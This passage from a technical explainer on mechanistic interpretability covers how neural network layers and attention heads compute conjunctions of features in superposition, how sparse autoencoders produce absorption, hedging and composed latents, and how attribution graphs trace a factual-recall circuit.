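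However, the neuron activates whenever the total exceeds 1, even if only one feature is present. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the output is 1, just as if both features were on at normal strength. In steering experiments, researchers often set a feature to several times its usual value. A "Texas" vector at double strength could therefore activate neurons that normally need both "Texas" and "capital", and the model might then behave as if the text had mentioned a capital.

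Weak steering has the opposite problem. With both features at half strength, the neuron's output is 0, so an experimenter would see no interaction. With both at double strength, the output is 3, but each feature alone now gives 1, so the interaction is still 1 and the remaining two thirds of the output is additive. Setting a feature to a negative value inhibits the neuron more than removing the feature does. If *a* is −1, *b* has to exceed 2 before the neuron responds, whereas if *a* is 0, *b* only has to exceed 1. Lindsey and colleagues used negative values to suppress features in the Dallas prompt.

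The neuron in the table has no margin for error because, when one feature is on, the total sits exactly at the threshold, and any positive interference from other features produces a nonzero output. A bias of −1.5, with the output doubled, gives the same four results and tolerates a total error of up to 0.5 when only one feature is on. Whether real interference stays that small depends on the width of the residual stream. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derives a bound for features stored in random directions. With 20 of a million features active, the bound shows that about 12,200 dimensions are enough for a 99% chance that every feature's reading is off by less than 0.25. The required width grows in proportion to the number of active features. It grows with the square of that number only if the guarantee must cover every possible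 combination, the case Garg and colleagues analysed.

### Gated layers

Many recent models use gated MLP layers. Each unit in these layers computes two different weighted sums of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. If one sum equals *a* and the other equals *b*, and we ignore the nonlinear function, the output is *ab*. For binary inputs, the output is again 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

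Gated units and the threshold neuron behave differently once the inputs are no longer binary. A gated unit multiplies its inputs, so with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 it outputs 0, and an over-strong feature can't make up for a missing one. But the product has no threshold or ceiling. Two features at half strength give 0.25, and two at double strength give 4. All of this output is interaction, because either feature alone gives 0. Doubling both steering vectors would therefore quadruple the interaction in a gated unit but leave it unchanged in the threshold neuron.

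In a real unit, each sum can include many features. If one sum is *a* + *c* and the other is *b* + *d*, the output is *ab* + *ad* + *cb* + *cd*, which responds to four pairs. Squaring also creates products, since (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the 2024 post that Hänni and colleagues later expanded into their paper, found that neurons that square their input can each compute many more conjunctions than neurons in its ReLU construction.

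### Attention as a match between features

Attention layers multiply features at one position by features at another. Each of a layer's several attention heads computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to. The inner product of the query with each key is the score for that key's position. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which determine how much information the head copies from each position.

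*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) breaks attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features. This is possible because the query and key vectors are both linear functions of the residual stream. If an SAE rewrites the stream at each position as a sum of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of one query-side latent and one key-side latent, plus terms from the bias and the SAE's reconstruction error. Each pair's term is the product of the two latents' strengths and a fixed coefficient, so it contributes only if the current position has the query feature and the other position has the key feature.

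An attention head can also detect two features at the same earlier position. Suppose the current query gives a score of 3 to each of two key features, "Texas" and "capital", and the text contains four words.

| Word | Key features | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Texas and capital | 6 | 0.91 |
| Houston | Texas | 3 | 0.05 |
| Sacramento | capital | 3 | 0.05 |
| banana | neither | 0 | 0.002 |

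Austin receives exp(6) / (exp(6) + 2 exp(3) + 1), or about 0.91, of the attention. The scores add, and the softmax turns the sum into a product, as it does with the logits at the output. In both cases, the result also depends on the competing scores. Without Austin in the text, Houston and Sacramento would get about 0.49 each, which is a union. With 100 more words like Houston, Austin would still score highest but receive only 0.16.

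Kamath and colleagues found a sum of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a text that mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended at a later "Aunt Mary", and the model completed it with "Sue". In the relevant heads, two separate matches raised the score of the same position. "Mary" on the query side matched "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and "name of an aunt or uncle" matched the same feature on the key side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little.

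They also intervened on the matches. In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, they removed the key-side feature for the name of an aunt or uncle from the attention scores in selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to steer roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, and they suspect that other heads compensate when fewer are steered. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. In another prompt, the model had to give the opposite of "petit" in French. Inhibiting the "opposite" features on the query side made it predict synonyms such as "faible", and inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

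For a multiple-choice question, the attention scores had both additive and multiplicative terms. Some heads generally tended to attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature because of the query-side bias, which is the additive part. The multiplicative part strengthened this tendency when the query position had features indicating that a multiple-choice answer was due. The method explains the scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing positions, and researchers still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

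### Does each conjunction need its own dimension?

An attention head can combine a query feature with a key feature more freely than it can combine two features at the current position. *Beyond Linearity in Attention Projections* (Karbevski, 2026) gives the example of a head that should look for something only when the text both expresses anger and asks a question. The query is a linear function of the residual stream, so "anger" and "question" each contribute to every score whether or not the other is present. If the head needs the conjunction "anger and question", an earlier MLP layer has to compute it and write it to the stream in a dimension of its own.

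This holds for the scores, but the softmax can still produce a rough AND. Suppose "anger" and "question" each add 3 to a position's score, and the only other position has a fixed score of 4.5. The first position receives 0.01 of the attention with neither feature, 0.18 with either one and 0.82 with both, so the interaction is 0.46. The head needs a separate conjunction feature only if this soft threshold is too gradual, or if different conjunctions would require incompatible scores.

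Karbevski calls the argument informal and speculative. He replaced the linear query with a small nonlinear network in a 124-million-parameter model, which lowered the validation loss by 2.4%. Widening the MLP layers of the original design, which added 12.5% more parameters outside the embeddings, lowered it by 0.9%. He trained each configuration once, and the best nonlinear version used six times the baseline's peak learning rate. He did not examine whether the new query networks computed conjunctions, so the improvement may have another cause.

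### Many conjunctions with few neurons

A layer with one neuron for each pair of features would need 499,500 neurons to cover 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer can detect all the pairs with far fewer neurons if only a few features are active at once. In their construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with a weight of 1 on each feature and a bias of −1. It activates when at least two features in its subset are active, so its output alone does not show which pair is present. To detect "Texas and capital", a linear probe averages the outputs of all the neurons that take both features as input.

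Suppose that 20 neurons read both "Texas" and "capital", and that two of these also read "French".

| Active features | Outputs of the 20 neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, capital | 1 from all 20 | 1.0 |
| Texas, capital, French | 1 from 18, 2 from 2 | 1.1 |
| Texas | 0 from all 20 | 0 |
| Texas, French | 1 from 2, 0 from 18 | 0.1 |

The errors of 0.1 come from the two neurons that also read "French". If "French" and some fourth feature are active but "Texas" and "capital" are not, the error comes only from neurons that read all four features, which are rarer. The error grows with the number of active features and shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons, so halving it takes about four times as many neurons.

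For *m* features and an error of at most ε, the theorem requires a number of neurons proportional to (log *m*)⁸/ε². This grows much more slowly than the number of pairs but is still very large in practice. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that (log₂ *m*)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. An error limit of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, so if the theorem's unspecified constant is near 1, the bound is about 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the roughly 500 billion pairs that a million features form. The proof would then not guarantee fewer neurons than pairs at this size, although the construction may need fewer neurons than the bound.

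The theorem also assumes that each input arrives separately. If the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly with the square root of *m* (the paper's abstract gives a weaker figure, *m*^(2/3)). The strength of each feature also has to be readable with a small error. A probe that can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it is not enough, because the separation can be arbitrarily narrow. Hänni and colleagues constructed two features that can be separated this way but whose AND remains inseparable after any single MLP layer.

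Errors build up when one layer's conjunctions feed the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute conjunctions with layers that correct those errors. They claim that a deep network of width *d* can imitate a logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Hänni and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2, in which small changes to the activations barely altered the output, as weak evidence that real models correct errors. In a model that corrects errors, a weak steering vector may have almost no effect and a somewhat stronger one may have a large effect.

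### How many conjunctions a network can compute

A layer needs far fewer dimensions to store features than to compute them. If few features are active at once, it can store the values of *N* conjunctions in about log *N* dimensions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a much higher minimum for computing them with a network design whose weights can be set to produce any list of *N* conjunctions in any order. Specifying the order takes about *N* log *N* bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, each with *d* × *d* weights of fixed precision, can hold only about *d*² bits, so *d* must be at least about √(*N* log *N*). The paper's construction comes close to this minimum when at most two inputs are active.

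Such a design can therefore support at most roughly as many conjunctions as it has weights. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives a similar estimate for attention, where one head can check for about one pair of query and key features per parameter before interference drowns out the signal.

Hänni and colleagues use fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's minimum, but this doesn't contradict it, because their layer always computes the same full set of pairs and the probes select the wanted ones. A fair comparison would also count the probes. The two groups' results also differ for deep circuits, where Adler and Shavit get close to *d*² conjunctions from width *d* and Hänni and colleagues get about *d*^1.5. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the larger figure to thresholding after every stage. Shi and colleagues reply, in effect, that exactness can't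 be the whole explanation, since any probe with an error below one half gives exact answers after a threshold. They give more weight to the differences between the tasks.

These results describe what weights could do, and the evidence that training finds such weights comes mostly from small networks. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over one of these networks. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. They concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target output, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

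In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the task without the mixing. When they penalised the square of the error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. When they penalised the fourth power, which weights large errors much more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In every pair of features they tested, moving one feature's pattern of activity to the other's neurons changed the output to the other feature, but the outputs averaged only about 0.81 of the correct size.

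This is good evidence that a trained layer can share neurons between functions, but it isn't evidence about AND because each function had only one input. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy model of the all-pairs AND task and describes its circuits as dense, unlike the sparse random connections in the proof. None of these networks is a language model.

### The dispute over exclusive-or

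Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes every pairwise AND readable by a linear probe. This result is relevant to a dispute that began in January 2024, when Sam Marks published *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Rohin Shah had claimed that if a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their exclusive or (XOR), even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks thought this very unlikely and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah's claim.

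The result is surprising because a linear probe that has access only to *a* and *b* can read their AND or their OR but not their XOR. The model has to compute the XOR and store it in another direction. Marks objected that there are too many XORs to store. If combinations of any size count, *N* features have about 2^*N* XORs, which is more than a billion for 30 features.

One answer is that the XORs are by-products and take up no extra capacity. For example, three neurons could have no bias and weights of 1 or −1 for *a* and *b*.

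| *a* | *b* | ReLU(*a* + *b*) | ReLU(*a* − *b*) | ReLU(*b* − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns add to *a* XOR *b*. Subtracting both from ReLU(*a* + *b*) and halving the result gives *a* AND *b*. No single neuron here computes either operation, and a layer with random weights will contain many neurons of each type. Likewise, the probe in Hänni and colleagues' proof adds the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. They suggest this could explain Marks's finding.

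A function of two binary features, *a* and *b*, has four values, so it can always be written as a weighted sum of a constant, *a*, *b* and *a* AND *b*. For example, *a* XOR *b* equals *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*). If *a*, *b* and any quantity that includes an interaction (a non-zero weight on *a* AND *b*) are linearly readable, then *a* AND *b* and *a* XOR *b* are too. A reply to Marks's post describes how such interactions might arise when a model computes many features with shared neurons. If *B* saturates a neuron that contributes to both *A* and *B*, the neuron's output for *A* will depend on whether *B* is present.

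Other explanations are that models compute certain XORs because they are useful. For instance, a "yes" or "no" answer is correct when it agrees with the facts, which is the negation of an XOR. The by-product explanation can be true of some pairs and the usefulness explanation of others. Neither implies that every XOR is easy to read, since a by-product may be too faint to detect among the noise. The colour of a stone in the Othello model, for example, is an XOR that linear probes read poorly.

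The dispute matters for probing in general because a feature *a* and its XOR with *b* are identical on any data in which *b* is always 0. A probe trained on such data may learn the XOR instead of *a*, and it will then give the wrong answer whenever *b* is 1. A successful probe also doesn't show that later layers use the information it detects, because a probe would succeed on an untrained network too. Testing whether they do requires changing the activations along the XOR direction, while leaving *a* and *b* unchanged, and observing whether the model's behaviour changes.

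### A neuron for "late" and "party"

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which can make features share neurons. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that some of these neurons compute relations. In its hypothetical examples, a neuron that responds to "late" and "party" might compute something like "fashionable", and one that responds to "late" and "meeting" might compute something like "problematic".

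His experiments used the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model. He trained an SAE and then a second network that predicted the SAE's errors from its latents, using weighted sums of latents and products of pairs. If relations between features make up much of what SAEs miss, the products should help considerably. The second network reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of that improvement came from the weighted sums and 4.5% from the products. When he trained all the parts together and measured how much the reconstruction distorted the model's output probabilities, the weighted sums alone reduced the distortion by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. The weighted sums could therefore capture most of what the products captured.

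Claflin also looked for interactions in behaviour, using texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. He held a unit from the product part of the network at various values and measured the effect on the logits of words typical of each combination. Formality and emotion interacted (*p* = 0.027), but he had picked the unit out of 7,500 for its sensitivity to those same four conditions, so this is weak evidence. The interaction was also significant even when he held the unit at zero. The texts that activated such units most strongly did not show a relation either, as they mostly contained the word "that" or punctuation marks.

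Other causes of polysemantic neurons are equally hard to rule out. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perpendicular features relative to the neurons makes the neurons polysemantic even when there is room for every feature. They also cite work in which the top examples for random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those for real neurons. The texts that activate a neuron most strongly are therefore poor evidence for any of these accounts.

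The four-case test, which compares a neuron's responses to neither word, each word alone, and both together, would be more informative. A neuron that only stores "late" and "party" in the same place should respond to either word alone. If it computes a relation between them, its response to the pair should exceed the sum of its responses to each word. Even then, that neuron alone might not identify the pair. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, a neuron that takes "late", "party" and "tax" as inputs responds equally to "late" with "party" and "late" with "tax", and only the average over many neurons distinguishes the two pairs.

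## Experiments with known features: parts or combinations

If an SAE latent responds only to red triangles, the model may have a feature for red triangles, or the SAE may have merged a feature for red with a feature for triangles. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so researchers have studied the question in small networks and datasets whose features they chose.

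### Three codes for coloured shapes

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares ways to represent coloured shapes with neurons that are either on or off. Suppose there are five colours and three shapes. A local code has one neuron for each of the 15 pairs. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle switches on the "red" and "circle" neurons. A dense code gives each pair its own pattern across all the neurons.

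| Code | Neurons for 15 pairs | Can show a red circle and a blue square at once | A linear reader can select "red" | A linear reader can select any set of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compositional | 8 | Not unambiguously | Yes | No |
| Dense | 4 | Not unambiguously | Usually not | No |

In the compositional code, a red circle with a blue square activates the same four neurons as a blue circle with a red square. A neuron that reads this code can detect red circles with a threshold. But it can't respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, because that requires the exclusive or of "black" and "triangle", which a linear readout can't compute from the separate features.

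A linear probe for "red" also succeeds on the local code, where it only has to add up the neurons for red circles, red triangles and red squares. Olah still thinks it is wrong to say that this code has a "red" feature. So a successful probe for the parts does not prove that a model represents them separately.

Olah's main point is that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. Ten on-off neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and ten features that can occur in any combination use all of them. If only one item is ever present at a time, the same neurons can represent 1,024 items in superposition, although retrieving them then takes a nonlinear step. Most real cases lie in between because only a few features are active at once. If at most two can be active, there are enough patterns for up to 44 features.

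### Why a sparsity penalty merges features

An SAE can describe the same activations with a dictionary of parts or a dictionary of combinations. Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" as perpendicular vectors of length 1 and adds them when it processes a red triangle. An SAE could reconstruct the sum exactly with one latent for each vector or with a single latent that points halfway between them.

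The usual sparsity penalty, L1, is proportional to the total strength of the active latents, with every dictionary direction held at length 1. The two separate latents have a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so the combined latent has a strength of about 1.41 and gets a smaller penalty. Some newer SAEs limit the number of active latents instead, and the combined latent has an advantage there too, because it counts as one latent rather than two.

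Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that this saving can also keep an SAE from learning other features. If two features are common and a third is rare, an SAE with three latents may use one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together, leaving none for the rare feature. A wider dictionary might not fix this, since it can use the extra latents for combinations in different proportions.

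In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with two sets of two features, which we can call red or blue and triangle or circle. Each input had one colour and one shape, and the four pairs were equally common. A small network compressed the four feature values into two numbers, then reconstructed the four values from those two. It stored red and blue in opposite directions along one axis, and triangle and circle in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the two compressed numbers.

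In the first version, the colour and the shape always had the same strength. The SAEs mostly learned directions between the axes, for pairs such as "red triangle". Of five SAEs with the same settings, only one found any of the original features. In the second version, the two strengths varied independently, and nearly all the SAEs learned the pairs, whatever the settings. An extra penalty for overlap between dictionary directions did not help the SAEs find the original features, because the four pair directions are as far apart as the four original ones.

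Commenters on the post objected that the SAEs had not failed. In the first version, every data point lies on a diagonal between the axes, so "red triangle" is the natural description, and one cannot tell from the data which axes the experimenters had in mind. Anders accepted this criticism and later doubted that the set-up was the best way to study the problem.

The second version is harder to dismiss, because the points fill a square and vary equally in every direction. The L1 penalty singles out the diagonals. If each strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the original features and about 0.94 for the pairs.

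Anders and colleagues also ran a version in which 75% of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape. More SAEs found the original features, but some still learned pairs. The penalty can't fully explain this. By the same calculation, it now averages 0.63 for the original features and 0.77 for the pairs, so the SAEs that learned pairs had settled on a worse solution than was available. Till noted that some SAEs in the first version had also failed to find the solution with the lowest penalty, and suggested that such a tiny network might get stuck easily.

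Two sets of two features are also a special case, because they form as many pairs as there are features. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there would be 200 features and 10,000 pairs, and each pair would be rare. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the parts in that case, and a commenter pointed to earlier toy experiments with many more features, where SAEs had done so under some settings. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can produce combinations that nobody put in as features, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in a language model.

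### Splitting and absorption

When researchers widen an SAE's dictionary, one latent is often replaced by several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using a task with known right answers, naming the first letter of a word. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open two-billion-parameter model from Google, and a published collection of SAEs for it. One SAE had two latents for words that start with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless because the two latents together still cover the concept.

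Absorption is a more serious problem. In another SAE, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S" but was inactive on the word "short", where a latent specific to "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for "starts with S" as the main latent's direction, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added roughly the same amount in the probe's direction.

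To see which latent mattered, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. This effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent before setting it to zero, so the latent had absorbed the information about the first letter.

They reproduced absorption in a toy model with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE found all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became the sum of the two features' directions. As with the red triangle, the sparsity penalty is 1.41 for one combined latent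 and 2 for two separate latents.

The toy model added its features, but the SAE's general latent was active only when the first feature was present without the second. An interaction between latents can therefore come from the SAE rather than the model. Someone who removes the "starts with S" latent will also find no effect on "short", even though the model uses the information that the word starts with S.

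Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

### Features that often occur together

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but can mix correlated features in a single latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with one latent on data with two features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common one. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent also included some of the second, at about a quarter of the first feature's weight. When the features were negatively correlated, it included a negative amount of the second.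 This mixing happens because reconstruction error is lower if the latent captures both features imperfectly than if it captures one perfectly. An SAE with a latent for each feature recovered both when they were merely correlated.

This effect, called hedging, shrank in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. Limiting an SAE to too few active latents also mixes features. On average, 2 features were active in a toy model from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), but the SAE could use only 1.8 latents. The latents mixed correlated features, more so when the correlation was stronger, but did not mix uncorrelated ones.

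These toy models store their features in perpendicular directions, which real models may not do. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied features with realistic correlations. They used 10,000 common words as the known features, recorded which ones occurred in each passage of a Wikipedia dataset, and trained small networks to compress and reconstruct these lists.

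Words that often occur together ended up with overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The twelve months lay in a circle, as Engels and colleagues had found in language models. When a passage contained all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

Reconstructing the word "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network could barely reconstruct it when it was the only word in the input, but did much better in real passages. In 81% of the test passages containing it, the other words improved its reconstruction. In similar passages without the word, a negative bias and a ReLU suppressed the false signal. Neither the word nor its usual context was enough alone, so the output behaved roughly like an AND of the two.

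This weakens the case for penalizing overlap between dictionary directions, a popular remedy. Till had proposed the penalty on the assumption that a model keeps its true features nearly perpendicular, but overlap was often part of how Prieto and colleagues' networks worked. The penalty might therefore push an SAE away from the true directions. Prieto and colleagues did not train SAEs on these networks, but they propose using the networks to test SAEs because the true features are known.

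### Changing the dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs require a small first group of latents to reconstruct the input without the others. This encourages general latents and reduces absorption. But the first group is in effect a very narrow SAE, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found more hedging in it. Weighting the groups differently improved the balance between absorption and hedging but did not eliminate either problem.

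*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a hierarchical SAE in which each general latent has a small SAE of its own. A "corgi" latent can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too, and each parent can have only one active child. The hierarchical SAE represents a corgi as the "dog" direction plus a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

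This design reconstructed activations from Gemma 2-2B better than an ordinary SAE did, and it showed less absorption on the first-letter task. Muchane and colleagues also compared the eight most active latents at the end of a sentence with those at the end of its translation. For English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. The design suits concepts that form a tree, but "red" and "triangle" do not, because neither is a kind of the other. A red triangle therefore needs either two parents or a child that repeats information from another branch.

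Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalizes an SAE for learning latents that combine concepts. Earlier work trained a smaller SAE on the dictionary directions of an existing one and found that it split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson trains both SAEs together and penalizes the main SAE whenever the smaller one can easily rebuild one of its directions from a few shared ones. On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5% but increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. The strongest penalty increased the correlation.

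Levinson also asked a language model to use a written description of each latent to tell real examples from altered ones. The average score rose slightly, from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 51.6% of matched latents improved. In the main example, the ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", and the new SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". The original latent scored 0.727, and its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

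The "too" latent was a union, active for either of two senses of the word, whereas a "red triangle" latent is an intersection, active only when both properties are present. Separating the two senses therefore doesn't show that the method can break an intersection into its parts. Levinson concedes that a single latent for Einstein may be a good use of the dictionary.

PolySAE takes the opposite approach and gives combinations a place of their own. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual way of computing the latents' strengths but add products to the reconstruction:

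**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ + λ Σᵢⱼ *f*ᵢ *f*ⱼ **e**ᵢⱼ + a similar term for triples

The vector **e**ᵢⱼ is what latents *i* and *j* add, beyond their separate directions, when both are active. In the paper's example, "star" and "coffee" together yield "Starbucks", which an ordinary SAE could represent only with a dedicated latent or as the sum of the "star" and "coffee" directions. Storing a separate vector for every pair would take far too many parameters, so PolySAE builds them all from a small shared set of directions. For GPT-2 small, this increases the parameter count by 3%. With λ and the corresponding weight for triples set to zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE.

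Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models with three types of SAE. Probes trained on its latents classified text better, with an average gain of about 8% in F1 score (which counts both missed cases and false alarms), while reconstruction error stayed about the same. The strength of the learned interactions had almost no correlation with how often two latents occurred together (0.06), whereas the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents correlated strongly with co-occurrence (0.82). Adding the interaction directions to the model's activations steered its output towards the combined meaning.

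The low correlation is good evidence that the product terms do more than record which latents occur together, but it is less clear that they match something the model computes. The sum over pairs includes each latent paired with itself, so part of the gain could come from the squares of single latents. Since the error barely changed, the products weren't needed to describe most of the activations. This fits Claflin's result that weighted sums could capture most of what products of latents did.

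### Artefact or conjunction?

A composite latent can be an artefact of the SAE or reflect a conjunction feature in the model. The toy experiments show that artefacts occur, because their data was built only from sums of parts. They can't rule out real conjunctions in language models, whose layers can compute them.

Bricken and colleagues suspected that their latents for "the" in physics text reflect combined features in the model, whereas Till explains the same latents as merged latents for "the" and for the topic. A name like "Starbucks" is a stronger candidate for a real conjunction. Its meaning doesn't follow from "star" and "coffee", so the model must have learned it separately.

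Even a real conjunction feature would probably end up in a merged latent. Suppose the model adds a third direction, perpendicular to the other two, whenever "red" and "triangle" occur together. This feature never occurs without its parts, which is the condition for absorption. Three separate latents would incur a sparsity penalty of 3, while one combined latent would incur √3, or about 1.73. The combined latent would have a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a latent that merged only "red" and "triangle". The merged latent would therefore look similar with or without a conjunction feature, and the same texts would activate it.

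Till suggested checking whether the direction of a composite latent is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for its parts. If it is, subtracting the parts leaves little remainder, and the latent is probably an artefact. The directions for the parts should come from examples in which only one part is present, because the SAE's own latents for them may have absorbed or mixed in other features.

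A remainder alone doesn't prove that the model has a conjunction feature, since hedging can leave traces of unrelated features in a latent. Three further results would make the case much stronger:

- The remainder is present in the activations when both parts are present, and nearly absent with either part alone.
- Removing it from the activations, while leaving the parts in place, changes the model's behaviour on the combination but not on either part.
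- It persists in SAEs with other widths and sparsity settings, and in SAEs trained on text in which the two parts rarely occur together.

Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short" comes closest to the second test, but it ran in the other direction. They removed the general feature from the specific latent and found that this feature accounted for the latent's effect on spelling. Applying the test to "the" in physics text would mean removing the directions for "the" and for physics, then checking whether the remainder still changes the predicted next word. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the path from latents to logits is nearly linear, so the remainder's effect on the logits would be the interaction.

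In a deeper model, a negative result at one layer would not be conclusive. The model might represent only "red" and "triangle" at that layer and compute the conjunction later, so the test has to be repeated at later layers.

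## Entity and relation in factual recall

Researchers have to follow features through the network to find the layer at which a model combines two concepts. Factual questions suit this work because they have two clear parts. "What is the capital of China?" contains an entity, China, and a relation, "capital of". The Dallas prompt has the same two parts, plus a preliminary step from Dallas to Texas.

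### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt with an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature active on a single prompt contributed to later features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

The first step is to train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Its units replace the layer's neurons. Researchers usually call these units features, although, like SAE latents, they need not match the model's own features. In the cross-layer version, each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

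The researchers then fit this replacement to one prompt. They run the original model, record its attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step, and hold these values fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, they add an error term to make up the difference. On this prompt, the result has the same activations and logits as the original model, but it may compute them differently.

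With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation threshold. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is then a simple product

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activity of the source and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the total weight of the linear paths between the two. If "Texas" has an activity of 2 and the weight is 1.5, the edge is 3. The total input of the target is the sum of its edges, including those from the prompt's tokens and from error terms.

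Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the parts with little influence on the output. The reduced graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then sort related features by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", partly because single features are often narrower than their labels. When Ameisen and colleagues ran twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve.

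### The Dallas circuit

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" feed "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before testing them on Claude itself.

Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". The two routes therefore seem to stay largely separate until they reach "say Austin". The intervention method prevents features below a chosen layer from reacting in ways the graph doesn't include, so some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the effects on the model's answers, such as the switch to "Sacramento" after they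 replaced Texas with California.

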